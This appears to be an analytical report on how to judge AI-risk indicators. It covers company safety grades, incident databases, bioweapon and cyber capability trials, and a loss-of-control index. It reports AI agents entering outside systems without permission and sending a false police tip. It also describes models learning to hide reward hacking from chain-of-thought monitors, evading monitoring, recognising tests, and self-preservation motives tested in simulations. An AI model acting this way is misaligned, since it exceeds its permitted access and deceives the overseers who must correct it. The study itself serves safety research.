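Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers behaviour the company considered significantly less severe than the incidents it had reported in July and September. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and described the real-world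 impact as minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, at their request and to protect their systems. This is sensible, but it means outsiders must largely rely on the company's own rating of severity. More is known about one case, in which a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police treated it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

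### What the indicators showed before and after

| Indicator | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Clock | 18 minutes (March 2026) | 18 minutes (5 September 2026), with no known move after the October report |
| Doomsday Clock | 85 seconds (January 2026) | 85 seconds until the next yearly review |
| Future of Life Institute's grade for OpenAI | C+ (winter 2025) | C (summer 2026) |
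| AI Incident Database | 362 incidents in 2025 | No full-year total for 2026 yet |

Neither clock moved in response. The Doomsday Clock didn't because it is set once a year, and a fast crisis can begin and end between two settings. For the AI Safety Clock, IMD said in March that the developments that could move the hand included autonomous agents working across organisations and models that coordinate with other AI systems.

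The July agents arguably did both. They worked for days on the systems of OpenAI, Hugging Face and a customer of a third company, and they divided the labour among themselves. Seven weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, IMD had not moved the clock's hand. IMD could answer that it was watching for agents in normal commercial use, or that it had not finished its next review, since its moves have come two to seven months apart. The second answer would be fair, but it would mean that IMD updates the clock too slowly to warn of events like these. If IMD later moves the hand and cites July as a reason, the move will not count as a forecast of the break-in.

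Beforehand, the clock had moved forward 11 minutes in 18 months. Each time, IMD gave the growing independence of agents as a reason, which was the right thing to worry about. But the clock has only ever moved forward, so any incident since late 2024 would have followed a forward move, whether or not the moves were useful as warnings.

OpenAI's grade fell, which was the right direction, but revisions to the index between the two editions may account for part of the drop.

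### Do company grades track disclosed incidents?

The Institute's reviewers grade companies on a mixture of practices and results. Academic ratings of safety frameworks are narrower, covering only the policies in which companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It publishes a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers who disagree can identify the exact score they dispute.

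Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%, so the marks are not low simply because the standard is out of reach. Some of the gaps are basic. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's practice may differ from what its framework promises. They also score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a very careful company that promises little would score badly. One of their findings nevertheless seems right after the events of July. They judged measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry, with most companies describing research directions instead of safeguards. This was a sound warning about the industry, but it gave little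 help in deciding which company was most at risk.

The Institute's grades allow a direct but very small test of that question. Of the nine companies it graded, Anthropic came first and OpenAI second, and both have disclosed that their agents broke into outside systems. If none of the other seven had a comparable case, there are 14 pairs of a company with an incident and a company without one, and the company with the incident has the better grade in all 14. As an indicator that should give dangerous companies worse grades, the grades therefore have an AUC of zero. If the two companies with incidents were picked at random from the nine, the chance that they would be the top two is one in 36.

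The result depends somewhat on the definition of an incident. In the 2025 "MechaHitler" episode, xAI's chatbot praised Hitler. Counting that episode would add xAI, which received a failing grade, to the list of companies with incidents. The AUC would then be between 0.22 and 0.33, depending on how xAI ranked against the other two companies with failing grades. A full list of such episodes would probably add other companies too.

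It would be absurd to conclude that good grades are a sign of danger. Anthropic and OpenAI test very capable agents on hacking, which gives them more opportunities for this kind of accident, and they told the public about it. The number of incidents a company publishes is

published incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share published.

An invented example shows how far this can mislead.

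| Company | Actual incidents | Share detected | Share published | Published incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 80% | 100% | 8 |
| Careless | 40 | 25% | 20% | 2 |

The careless company has four times as many incidents as the careful one but publishes a quarter as many. Finding incidents can require a very large search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a review that found four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. A company that had not looked would have reported no incidents and might sincerely have believed there were none.

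A company that discloses more tends to get a better grade from the Institute, and it will also have more incidents on record. Good grades and long incident lists would therefore tend to go together even if the grades had nothing to do with safety.

A fairer outcome record would separate incidents that a company found in its own files from those that a victim or another outsider found first. Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself, so the public would have learned of it whatever OpenAI did. But Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the incident might have stayed in the record without a developer's name, and OpenAI would have looked safer than Anthropic.

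### How incident databases collect and classify cases

Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors decide which to accept and group those about the same event under one incident number. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and group news articles about AI incidents, which helps explain its much larger totals. Both normally count an incident only if the news has covered it.

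An incident count gives every incident the same weight, so the July break-in would add one to the total, just as a chatbot giving a customer wrong information would. An indicator of catastrophe also has to measure how bad each case was, which MIT's AI Incident Tracker tries to do. It uses a language model to read the AI Incident Database's reports and classify each incident by the severity of ten types of harm, the risk level under the EU's AI Act, the cause, the general area of risk and a more specific category within that area.

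MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) checks such ratings against people's. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using only the reports and the same instructions as the models. They discussed their differences and agreed on a final answer for each incident. The researchers compared these answers with eight models' ratings of the same incidents.

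The most important result is the agreement between the two human reviewers. MIT measured it for severity and EU risk level with a *weighted kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The reviewers scored 0.56 on EU risk level but only 0.31 on severity, where their squared disagreements were 69% as large as chance would have produced. If two informed readers of the same report differ this much about how serious the harm was, a small rise in the number of "severe" incidents means very little.

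Several models matched the agreed severity ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk level. The researchers then asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. They tested each clarification separately and all five together. With all five, Opus 4.6 reached or passed the human level on every one of the five classifications. It also gave the same answer 94% of the time when asked repeatedly, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

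This is a promising pilot, but the comparison favours the models. MIT measured the people against each other and the models against the agreed answers. Each reviewer had helped write those answers and would probably have matched them better than they matched the other reviewer, so a fair human baseline would be higher. MIT also chose the best instructions using the same ten incidents it used for the final scores, a mistake that can also inflate a back-test. On several of the classifications, a single incident changes the score by ten percentage points. MIT acknowledges that the sample was small and plans a larger study with some incidents held back.

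MIT also intends to reclassify the whole database with the new model and instructions. Rating every year the same way is better than changing raters halfway through, but the number of severe incidents in 2024 may change even if no one learns anything new about 2024. That is another reason to save the old figures.

### More harm, more use or more reporting

The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% in 2025. That total is the product of how much people use AI, how often a use causes an incident, and what share of incidents gets reported. In a hypothetical case where use grew by 30% and the share reported rose from 20% to 24%, the count would rise by 56% even if the rate of incidents per use stayed the same.

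Even then, the number of actual incidents would have grown by 30%. This total is more relevant to the chance of a catastrophe than the rate per use, since more uses provide more opportunities for something to go very wrong. The rate per use is the figure that should matter to someone deciding whether to use a particular AI tool.

To work out the rate per use, a scorer needs a measure of use, such as the number of tasks that agents carry out. Estimating the share reported is harder, but biologists have a method for a similar problem, counting animals they mostly cannot see. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch already carry a mark. Two incident databases could serve as the two catches. If they work independently, the total number of incidents is roughly

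incidents in the first × incidents in the second ÷ incidents in both.

If one database lists 300 incidents, another lists 400, and 100 appear in both, the estimated total is 1,200. Suppose that a year later they list 450 and 600, with 225 in both. Each count has risen by half but the estimate is still 1,200, so all the growth in the counts came from better reporting. If only 150 had appeared in both, the estimate would have been 1,800, and all the growth would have come from more incidents.

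The databases would first have to use the same definition of an incident. They are also not independent, because both depend on the news, and a widely covered story is likely to end up in both. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The trend could still be informative if the bias stayed about the same from year to year, but it might not. Anthropic published its October report as part of an effort to describe its models' behaviour more often, and news coverage of such reports will add incidents to both databases at once.

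The method would miss some cases because no journalist could have found them. For example, OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages in May, and for two months only people at OpenAI could have counted this as an incident.

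## Capability tests and danger thresholds compared with later findings

Developers can judge how dangerous a model is before release by testing it against capability thresholds, without waiting for incidents. Some decisions based on these tests are now old enough to compare with later evidence.

### From test scores to a danger level

A threshold starts as a description in words. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

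No test directly measures whether a model fits the description in a danger threshold, so developers choose tasks that an attacker would have to complete, such as fixing a failed experiment or planning how to obtain materials. They give these tasks to the model, or to people who have its help, usually with safeguards off because refusals would hide its capabilities. They compare the scores with cut-offs, and somebody judges whether the results as a whole fit the description. For biological and similar weapons, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the possible attacks, the company's own tests and tests by outsiders. It also considers whether the model detected that it was being tested or underperformed on purpose.

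The results may show that a model is clearly below the threshold or clearly above it, or they may be too close to tell. "Cannot rule out" describes the unclear case, which some policies treat as if the model were above the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company must apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it.

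A trigger that applies whenever a developer cannot rule out a breach depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the danger. Suppose the limit is that AI may multiply people's success at a task by no more than 2.8, and the true figure for some model is 1.5. A small trial might place the figure between 0.6 and 3.8, which would not rule out a breach. A large trial might place it between 1.2 and 1.9, which would. Imprecise tests therefore activate the trigger more often, and better tests may stop activating it even if the models are no safer. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, and it gives developers a motive to pay for better tests.

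It also means that a false alarm isn't necessarily a mistake, because the developer has chosen to accept some false alarms. A scorer also has to consider the downsides of the response before calling a particular alarm an over-reaction.

### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce spam and abuse in bulk. OpenAI had no formal threshold and relied largely on its judgement of how convincing the text was. It released larger versions in stages over nine months, ending with the full model in November.

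When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the version half its size, which was already public, scored 6.72, so the last stage of the release made little difference to how convincing the text was.

The warning about GPT-2 is easier to check than most warnings that people acted on, such as those about the year 2000 computer bug, because OpenAI eventually stopped withholding the full model. Two Brown University graduates published their own copy in August 2019, and OpenAI released the original that November. The feared flood of machine-written propaganda did not follow.

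OpenAI's own view has changed too. In 2022, it wrote that people had misused its later GPT-3 models for many purposes besides disinformation, including spam for dubious medical products. In a 2025 statement on safety, it cited GPT-2 as a system it had treated with far more caution than its apparent power called for. It linked that caution to an older belief that highly capable AI would arrive in a single leap.

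The warning was wrong about GPT-2, but the type of misuse it described was real. In 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that used its newer models, although none seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them. A scorer should record the 2019 warning as a false alarm, but a fairly minor one, since it delayed outside researchers' access by a few months.

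### The biological safeguards of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them, but Opus 4 did so much better on key tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that the company "could not rule out the need". OpenAI made a similar decision in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

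One of Anthropic's tests shows how close such a decision can be. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *Primers • Claude 4* reports that average scores were 25% without Opus 4 and 63% with it, each plus or minus 13 points. The model multiplied the score by 2.53, which was below the limit of 2.8.

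The control group averaged 25%, so the group with Claude needed 70% to reach the limit. It fell seven points short, about half the stated margin of error. The result would also have reached the limit if the control group had averaged 22.5%, which could have happened if one of its nine members had scored 23 points lower. The trial could not show which side of the limit Opus 4 was on, so "cannot rule out" was an accurate description of this evidence.

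The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic as saying that expert testers noted "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process. But both Claude 4 models made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

Anthropic also said in the announcement that it had ruled out the need for protections stronger than ASL-3. Later tests could contradict that claim, unlike its statement that it was unsure. The levels a developer rules out therefore deserve the most attention from a scorer judging how good its tests are.

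The safeguards imposed a moderate burden. They included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model and filters that block a narrow class of dangerous answers. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters would sometimes affect legitimate questions, and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether developers' tests measure how much a model could help amateurs make biological weapons. One doubt is that turning a good written plan into a working weapon takes skills that people mostly learn through practice, such as keeping cells free of contamination, and written tests leave these out.

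*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of those skills, the one whose results forecasters overestimated. The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off. These models included Opus 4, so the trial is a partial check on Anthropic's decision.

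Participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed three tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. The researchers registered this measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

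| Trial | Measure | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues | Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Average score for a written plan | 25% | 63% | 2.53 |

On the main measure, the group with AI did slightly worse, but the confidence interval includes anything from a three-quarters reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase. So few people finished that one more success in the AI group would have made the two groups' counts equal. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. They had planned for far higher completion rates.

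AI looked more helpful when the researchers measured partial progress. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it still makes a small benefit more likely than none.

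For novices like those in the trial, a very large effect from mid-2025 models now looks unlikely. This is moderate evidence that the 2025 safeguards came before novices could get much practical help from AI. However, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project, so it did not measure how AI affects an entire attempt to make a weapon.

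The result is even weaker evidence about skilled users. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials, which a novice may not notice. A trained biologist could reject the bad answers and use the good ones. Experts may need help with only one or two difficult steps, and an average over all steps would hide that benefit, even if they gain less overall because they already know most of what a model can tell them. The danger also depends on the few most able and determined people, and we can learn little about them from an average over 77 students.

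Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. Newer models may help more, and people may get better at using them. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

*Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports another trial of written virology work. The control group scored 0.27 on average, and the group using the new model scored 0.68. Plans made with the new model still contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for plans made with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The drop in failures is a reason for concern, but only another laboratory trial could show whether novices using the new model are more successful at the bench.

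Trials on a computer are quicker to repeat than laboratory trials and can cover more subjects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested one group of ten people without a science background on written questions, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience on longer coding tasks. Such trials can detect an increase in what AI lets people work out, but they can't replace watching people try to grow cells.

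### Cyber tests and real software

The gap between a test and a real attack is much smaller for software, because a model can attack a real program directly. The main test results changed quickly in 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Model | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex | Below OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as "High", as a precaution |
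| March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | Finds 22 flaws in the Firefox browser, but produces a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Produces 181 working attacks when Anthropic repeats the Firefox experiment |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Meets OpenAI's "Critical" level |

OpenAI's ratings rose from below "High" to "Critical" in less than nine months. *AI 2027* had forecast that AI would not find and exploit many software flaws by itself until early 2027.

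None of this shows that the early assessments were wrong. GPT-5.2-Codex may well have belonged below "High", and Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic said in March that this gap was unlikely to last. It would be an under-reaction to use one model's assessment as a forecast for the next model.

However, the tests could have given more warning. Opus 4.6 had already solved nearly every task in Cybench, a widely used set of hacking exercises. Once a model scores close to 100%, a test cannot show how much better its successor is. The Firefox experiment showed the difference because it was hard enough that Opus 4.6 failed almost every time.

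Attacks also consist of many steps that must all work, which can make progress look sudden. For example, if an attack takes ten steps and a model succeeds at each step 70% of the time, it will complete the attack about 3% of the time (0.7^10). If the next model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it will complete the attack about 60% of the time. A test of single steps would show steady improvement, while a test of whole attacks would show almost nothing and then a jump. Developers need single-step tests for early warning and whole-attack tests to show when the danger has arrived.

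A low success rate can also be dangerous if an attacker can try many times. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Two successes in several hundred attempts was therefore already a warning. However, Anthropic had removed some of Firefox's defences for the experiment, so the attacks would not have worked on an ordinary user's browser. By July, OpenAI's agents were breaking into another company's servers, although nobody had asked them to.

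### A reading that fell while the behaviour continued

Some of the most useful indicators come from what models write while they work. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, which means taking a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes.

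*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, presented monitoring a model's written reasoning as a promising way to watch models, but also found that training a model to avoid suspicious reasoning could teach it to hide what it was doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, in which a penalty meant for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The training run was small and was not part of any model that Google released.

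| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Hacking-related terms in its reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Share of shortcuts the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, but anyone who watched only the reasoning would have seen a 61% fall and concluded that the training was working. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. By that estimate, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by only a tenth.

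Suppose a model scores 0.9 on average when it takes a shortcut and 0.5 when it does honest work, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 0.6.

| What the model does | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Takes a shortcut silently | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Training strengthens whatever scores best. Hiding a shortcut doesn't improve the score unless open shortcuts are penalised. With that penalty, honest work scores higher than an open shortcut, but a hidden shortcut scores higher still. Training therefore favours hidden shortcuts whenever they occur, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

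A similar run supports this explanation. Google excluded the reasoning from the penalty's input, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Two small runs are not much evidence, but their results are consistent with OpenAI's earlier finding.

A related effect can appear even when nobody penalises talk of shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with a common penalty for outputs that differ from what the model would have produced before training. The model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A likely explanation is that honest-looking reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written.

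The obvious remedy is to keep the indicator out of the training. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes reinforcement learning that rewarded a model only for its actions, without ever looking at its reasoning, although an earlier stage of training had put some pressure on the reasoning. This protects the indicator from one source of damage, but a model may also be able to control its reasoning for other reasons. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all current models on a test of this ability, which nobody knew when the model came out because the test did not yet exist.

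Indicators that measure companies can also improve without a fall in risk. If investors or regulators reward a good safety grade, a company can earn one by becoming safer or by writing better documents, and writing better documents is usually easier. A fall in measured risk is therefore most convincing when a second measure, which nobody has tried to improve, also falls.

### Predicting loss of control in simulations

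*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tests an index built from many small measurements. Drawing on theories of crime, it assumes that an AI system escapes human control only if three factors are present at the same time.

| Factor | What the tests look for |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Exploring beyond the task, self-preservation, seeking power, favouring AI over people, flattering users |
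| Harm-enabling capability | Working without people, hacking, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Monitoring evasion | Recognising the situation, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion, sabotage |

Twenty-nine sets of tasks cover these 13 aspects. Each factor gets a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers multiply the three scores. A model with scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 would get 0.14, and a model with no misaligned motive would get zero however capable it was. Averaging would give a harmless but capable model a fairly high score, so multiplying makes sense if all three factors are necessary.

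To check the index, the team built 20 simulated situations with 20 versions of each, for a total of 400 cases. In one situation, an agent short of memory could free some by shutting down another agent's program. A case counted as a failure only if the agent completed the harmful action and another AI model did not detect it when reading the record afterwards.

Across 13 models, the correlation between index score and average failure rate was 0.84. With so few models, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.95. The index was worse at predicting which model would fail in which situation, with a correlation of 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

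Capability alone did not explain the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often, which the researchers attribute to differences in monitoring evasion. Models also differed much more in hacking and independent work than in their knowledge of dangerous weapons, so an index based mainly on knowledge would not have distinguished them well.

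The correlation probably makes the index look more predictive than it is, because the tests and the simulations overlap heavily. Each situation combined one aspect from each factor, and the team predicted failures in it from the scores for those same aspects. In some situations, the instructions also came close to ordering the misconduct. In one, they told the agent to keep a hidden copy of malicious code and leave it out of its report. A model that fails there has followed a harmful instruction, which is worrying but different from forming a harmful aim of its own. Comparing the index with a simpler predictor, such as how often a model obeys harmful requests, would show how much the other tests add.

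The simulation is still useful evidence because, as with a back-test, a bad result would have been a good reason to distrust the index. The index's success shows that fairly cheap tests can predict the results of longer, more expensive ones and can help developers decide which models to examine first. The researchers also did not have to wait for a disaster, and they could put every model in exactly the same situation, which is impossible when relying on records of real incidents.

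The simulations give some support to the index's ranking of models, but they don't show how often such situations arise in real use, so a score of 0.14 can't be read as a 14% probability. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, which Huang and colleagues consider too low to enable loss of control. But nobody has observed a real loss of control at any score, and the simulations don't show where the dangerous level begins, so that level remains unknown.

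Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The 13 models averaged 0.71 on recognising their situation, the highest of the five aspects of evasion. If the models that behave best in simulations are just the best at noticing them, the ranking could be wrong about which models are safest. Comparing the scores with failures that outsiders later find in ordinary use would help to check this.

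The team also used the index to make a model safer, training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on the motives on which it had scored badly. The failure rate in the 400 cases fell from 32% to 25%. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect reduced the rate to 22%. This is better evidence than a lower index score would have been, because the failures came from separate simulations. If developers also began to train models on the simulations, a further fall in the failure rate could mean either safer models or, as in Google's run, better-hidden failures.

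## Building an indicator that can be checked

The index that Huang and colleagues tested ranked 13 models fairly well, but nobody knows at what score a model becomes dangerous. The publisher of a new indicator could avoid this and most of the other problems described so far by settling a few matters before the first reading. Few of these cost much money, and the main sacrifice is that the publisher can no longer decide later what a reading meant.

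### Eight steps

1. Name the outcome, and a ladder of lesser outcomes below it. IMD has described midnight on its clock in two different ways, so nobody could say for certain whether midnight had come. A ladder for loss of control might start with an AI agent that enters an outside organisation's systems without permission. Higher rungs could be an agent that stays there for more than a day, an event that kills 50 people and one that kills a million.

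2. Give a probability and a period for every rung. No later finding could have contradicted OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" a danger. The period should always have the same length, such as the next 12 months, because a probability with a fixed end date should fall as the date approaches.

3. Save each reading on the day it appears, with the data and the program that produced it, and leave a copy with somebody else. The Atrocity Forecasting Project had not kept its risk scores, and when its members ran the model again, a country it had missed moved up far enough to count as a hit.

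4. Name the simple rules that the indicator has to beat, such as "no change" or "the same rate as last year". Most entries in the second-to-last VIEWS contest did worse than "no change" on common measures, which a reader of their scores alone would not have guessed.

5. Appoint judges who do not see the readings, and give them written rules on what counts. People who know how something ended overrate how likely it was, even when told to ignore the ending. There should be at least two judges, and the publisher should report how often they agree, since MIT's two reviewers often disagreed about how severe an incident was.

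6. Log what people do in response to a reading, at the time they do it. Without such records, nobody can tell a false alarm from a disaster that someone prevented, as the argument over the year 2000 computer bug shows.

7. Test the indicator again every year on the newest readings. The Task Force model caught 86% of onsets in one decade and 35% in the next.

8. Publish the misses and false alarms along with the hits. The Early Warning Project had ten years of old lists to score in 2024, but its report gave only a back-test.

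Independent judges are probably the largest expense. A small publisher could share them with other publishers, because all indicators that use the same ladder can be checked against one outcome record.

### When a probability justifies acting

Suppose a precaution costs C and would avoid a loss of L if the event happened. Somebody who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Somebody who does not will lose L with probability p, which is an average loss of p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

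p > C / L.

If a company can spend $2 million isolating a test network to avoid a $100 million break-in, it should do so whenever the probability of the break-in is above 2%. Delaying the model for six months might cost $20 million, so it would be justified only above 20%. A reading of 5% therefore justifies isolating the network but not delaying the model. Readers with different costs need different cut-offs, which is a reason to publish the probability itself instead of a single alarm.

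If a warning doesn't include a probability, the precision of past warnings can be used as p, so the Task Force's warnings justified responses that cost less than 7% of the loss they would avoid. A precaution that works only half the time avoids half as much loss, so the probability needed to justify it doubles.

The rule is hardest to use for the events that matter most, because the user has to tell small probabilities apart. LEAP's median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. A precaution that costs 0.5% of the loss it would avoid is therefore worth taking if progress is rapid, but not if it is slow.

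### What a decade without a catastrophe proves

Waiting will not settle this. If the chance of a catastrophe is p in each year and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For ten years without a catastrophe, it gives an upper limit of 30% on the yearly probability, and the exact limit is 26%. A decade without a catastrophe therefore rules out only yearly probabilities above about one in four. Showing that the yearly probability is below 0.5% would take about 600 years without a catastrophe.

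A decade without a catastrophe also does little to show which of two small probabilities is more accurate. A forecaster who put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.1% would have given such a decade a 99% chance, and one who put it at 2% would have given it an 82% chance. Even this limited evidence assumes that the risk is the same each year, and a decade with weaker models is less informative about the next decade if the models are stronger.

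Precursors are more frequent than catastrophes, but just counting them does not lower the bound. Suppose 200 agents escape from test environments in ten years and none causes a catastrophe. The upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per escape is 3/200, or 1.5%. At 20 escapes a year, the yearly probability could still be as high as about 30%, which is the same bound the formula gave without counting escapes.

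The bound improves only with separate evidence about the step that has never failed. Suppose ten of the 200 agents, about one a year, reached the controls of a power grid, and a final safeguard stopped each of them. Engineers then attack a copy of that safeguard 300 times, and it always holds. The bound on its failure rate is 1%, so the bound on a catastrophe by this route is roughly 1% a year. If the safeguard held through 600 attacks, the bound would be roughly 0.5% a year. Engineers can stage 600 attacks without waiting 600 years for real ones, but the staged attacks must be as good as a real agent's, and they provide no evidence about other routes.

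Precursors have a second use, which is to give forecasters something to be right or wrong about every few months.

### Choosing components by what would change people's minds

A publisher who wants to combine several measures into an index has thousands to choose from. One way to choose is to ask well-informed people which events would most change their estimate of the danger. Forecasters call such an event a *crux*.

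The usual way to rank cruxes is by *value of information*. Let p be somebody's current probability of the catastrophe and q the probability that the crux happens. Let p₁ be their probability of the catastrophe if the crux happens, and p₀ if it does not. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write the value as

VOI = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀), where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x).

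H(x) measures uncertainty. It is zero when x is 0 or 1 and highest when x is 0.5. The value of a crux is the amount of uncertainty that learning its answer should remove on average. Dividing by H(p) gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the crux would remove.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate rises to 28%, and otherwise it falls to 15.7%. Learning whether this happened would remove only about 2% of her uncertainty, but few of the questions in the study did better.

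That study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with eleven participants who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical. After eight weeks, the median worried participant put the chance of extinction or permanent collapse due to AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. The table shows each group's median for how much of their uncertainty some of the cruxes would remove.

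| What might happen by 2030 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
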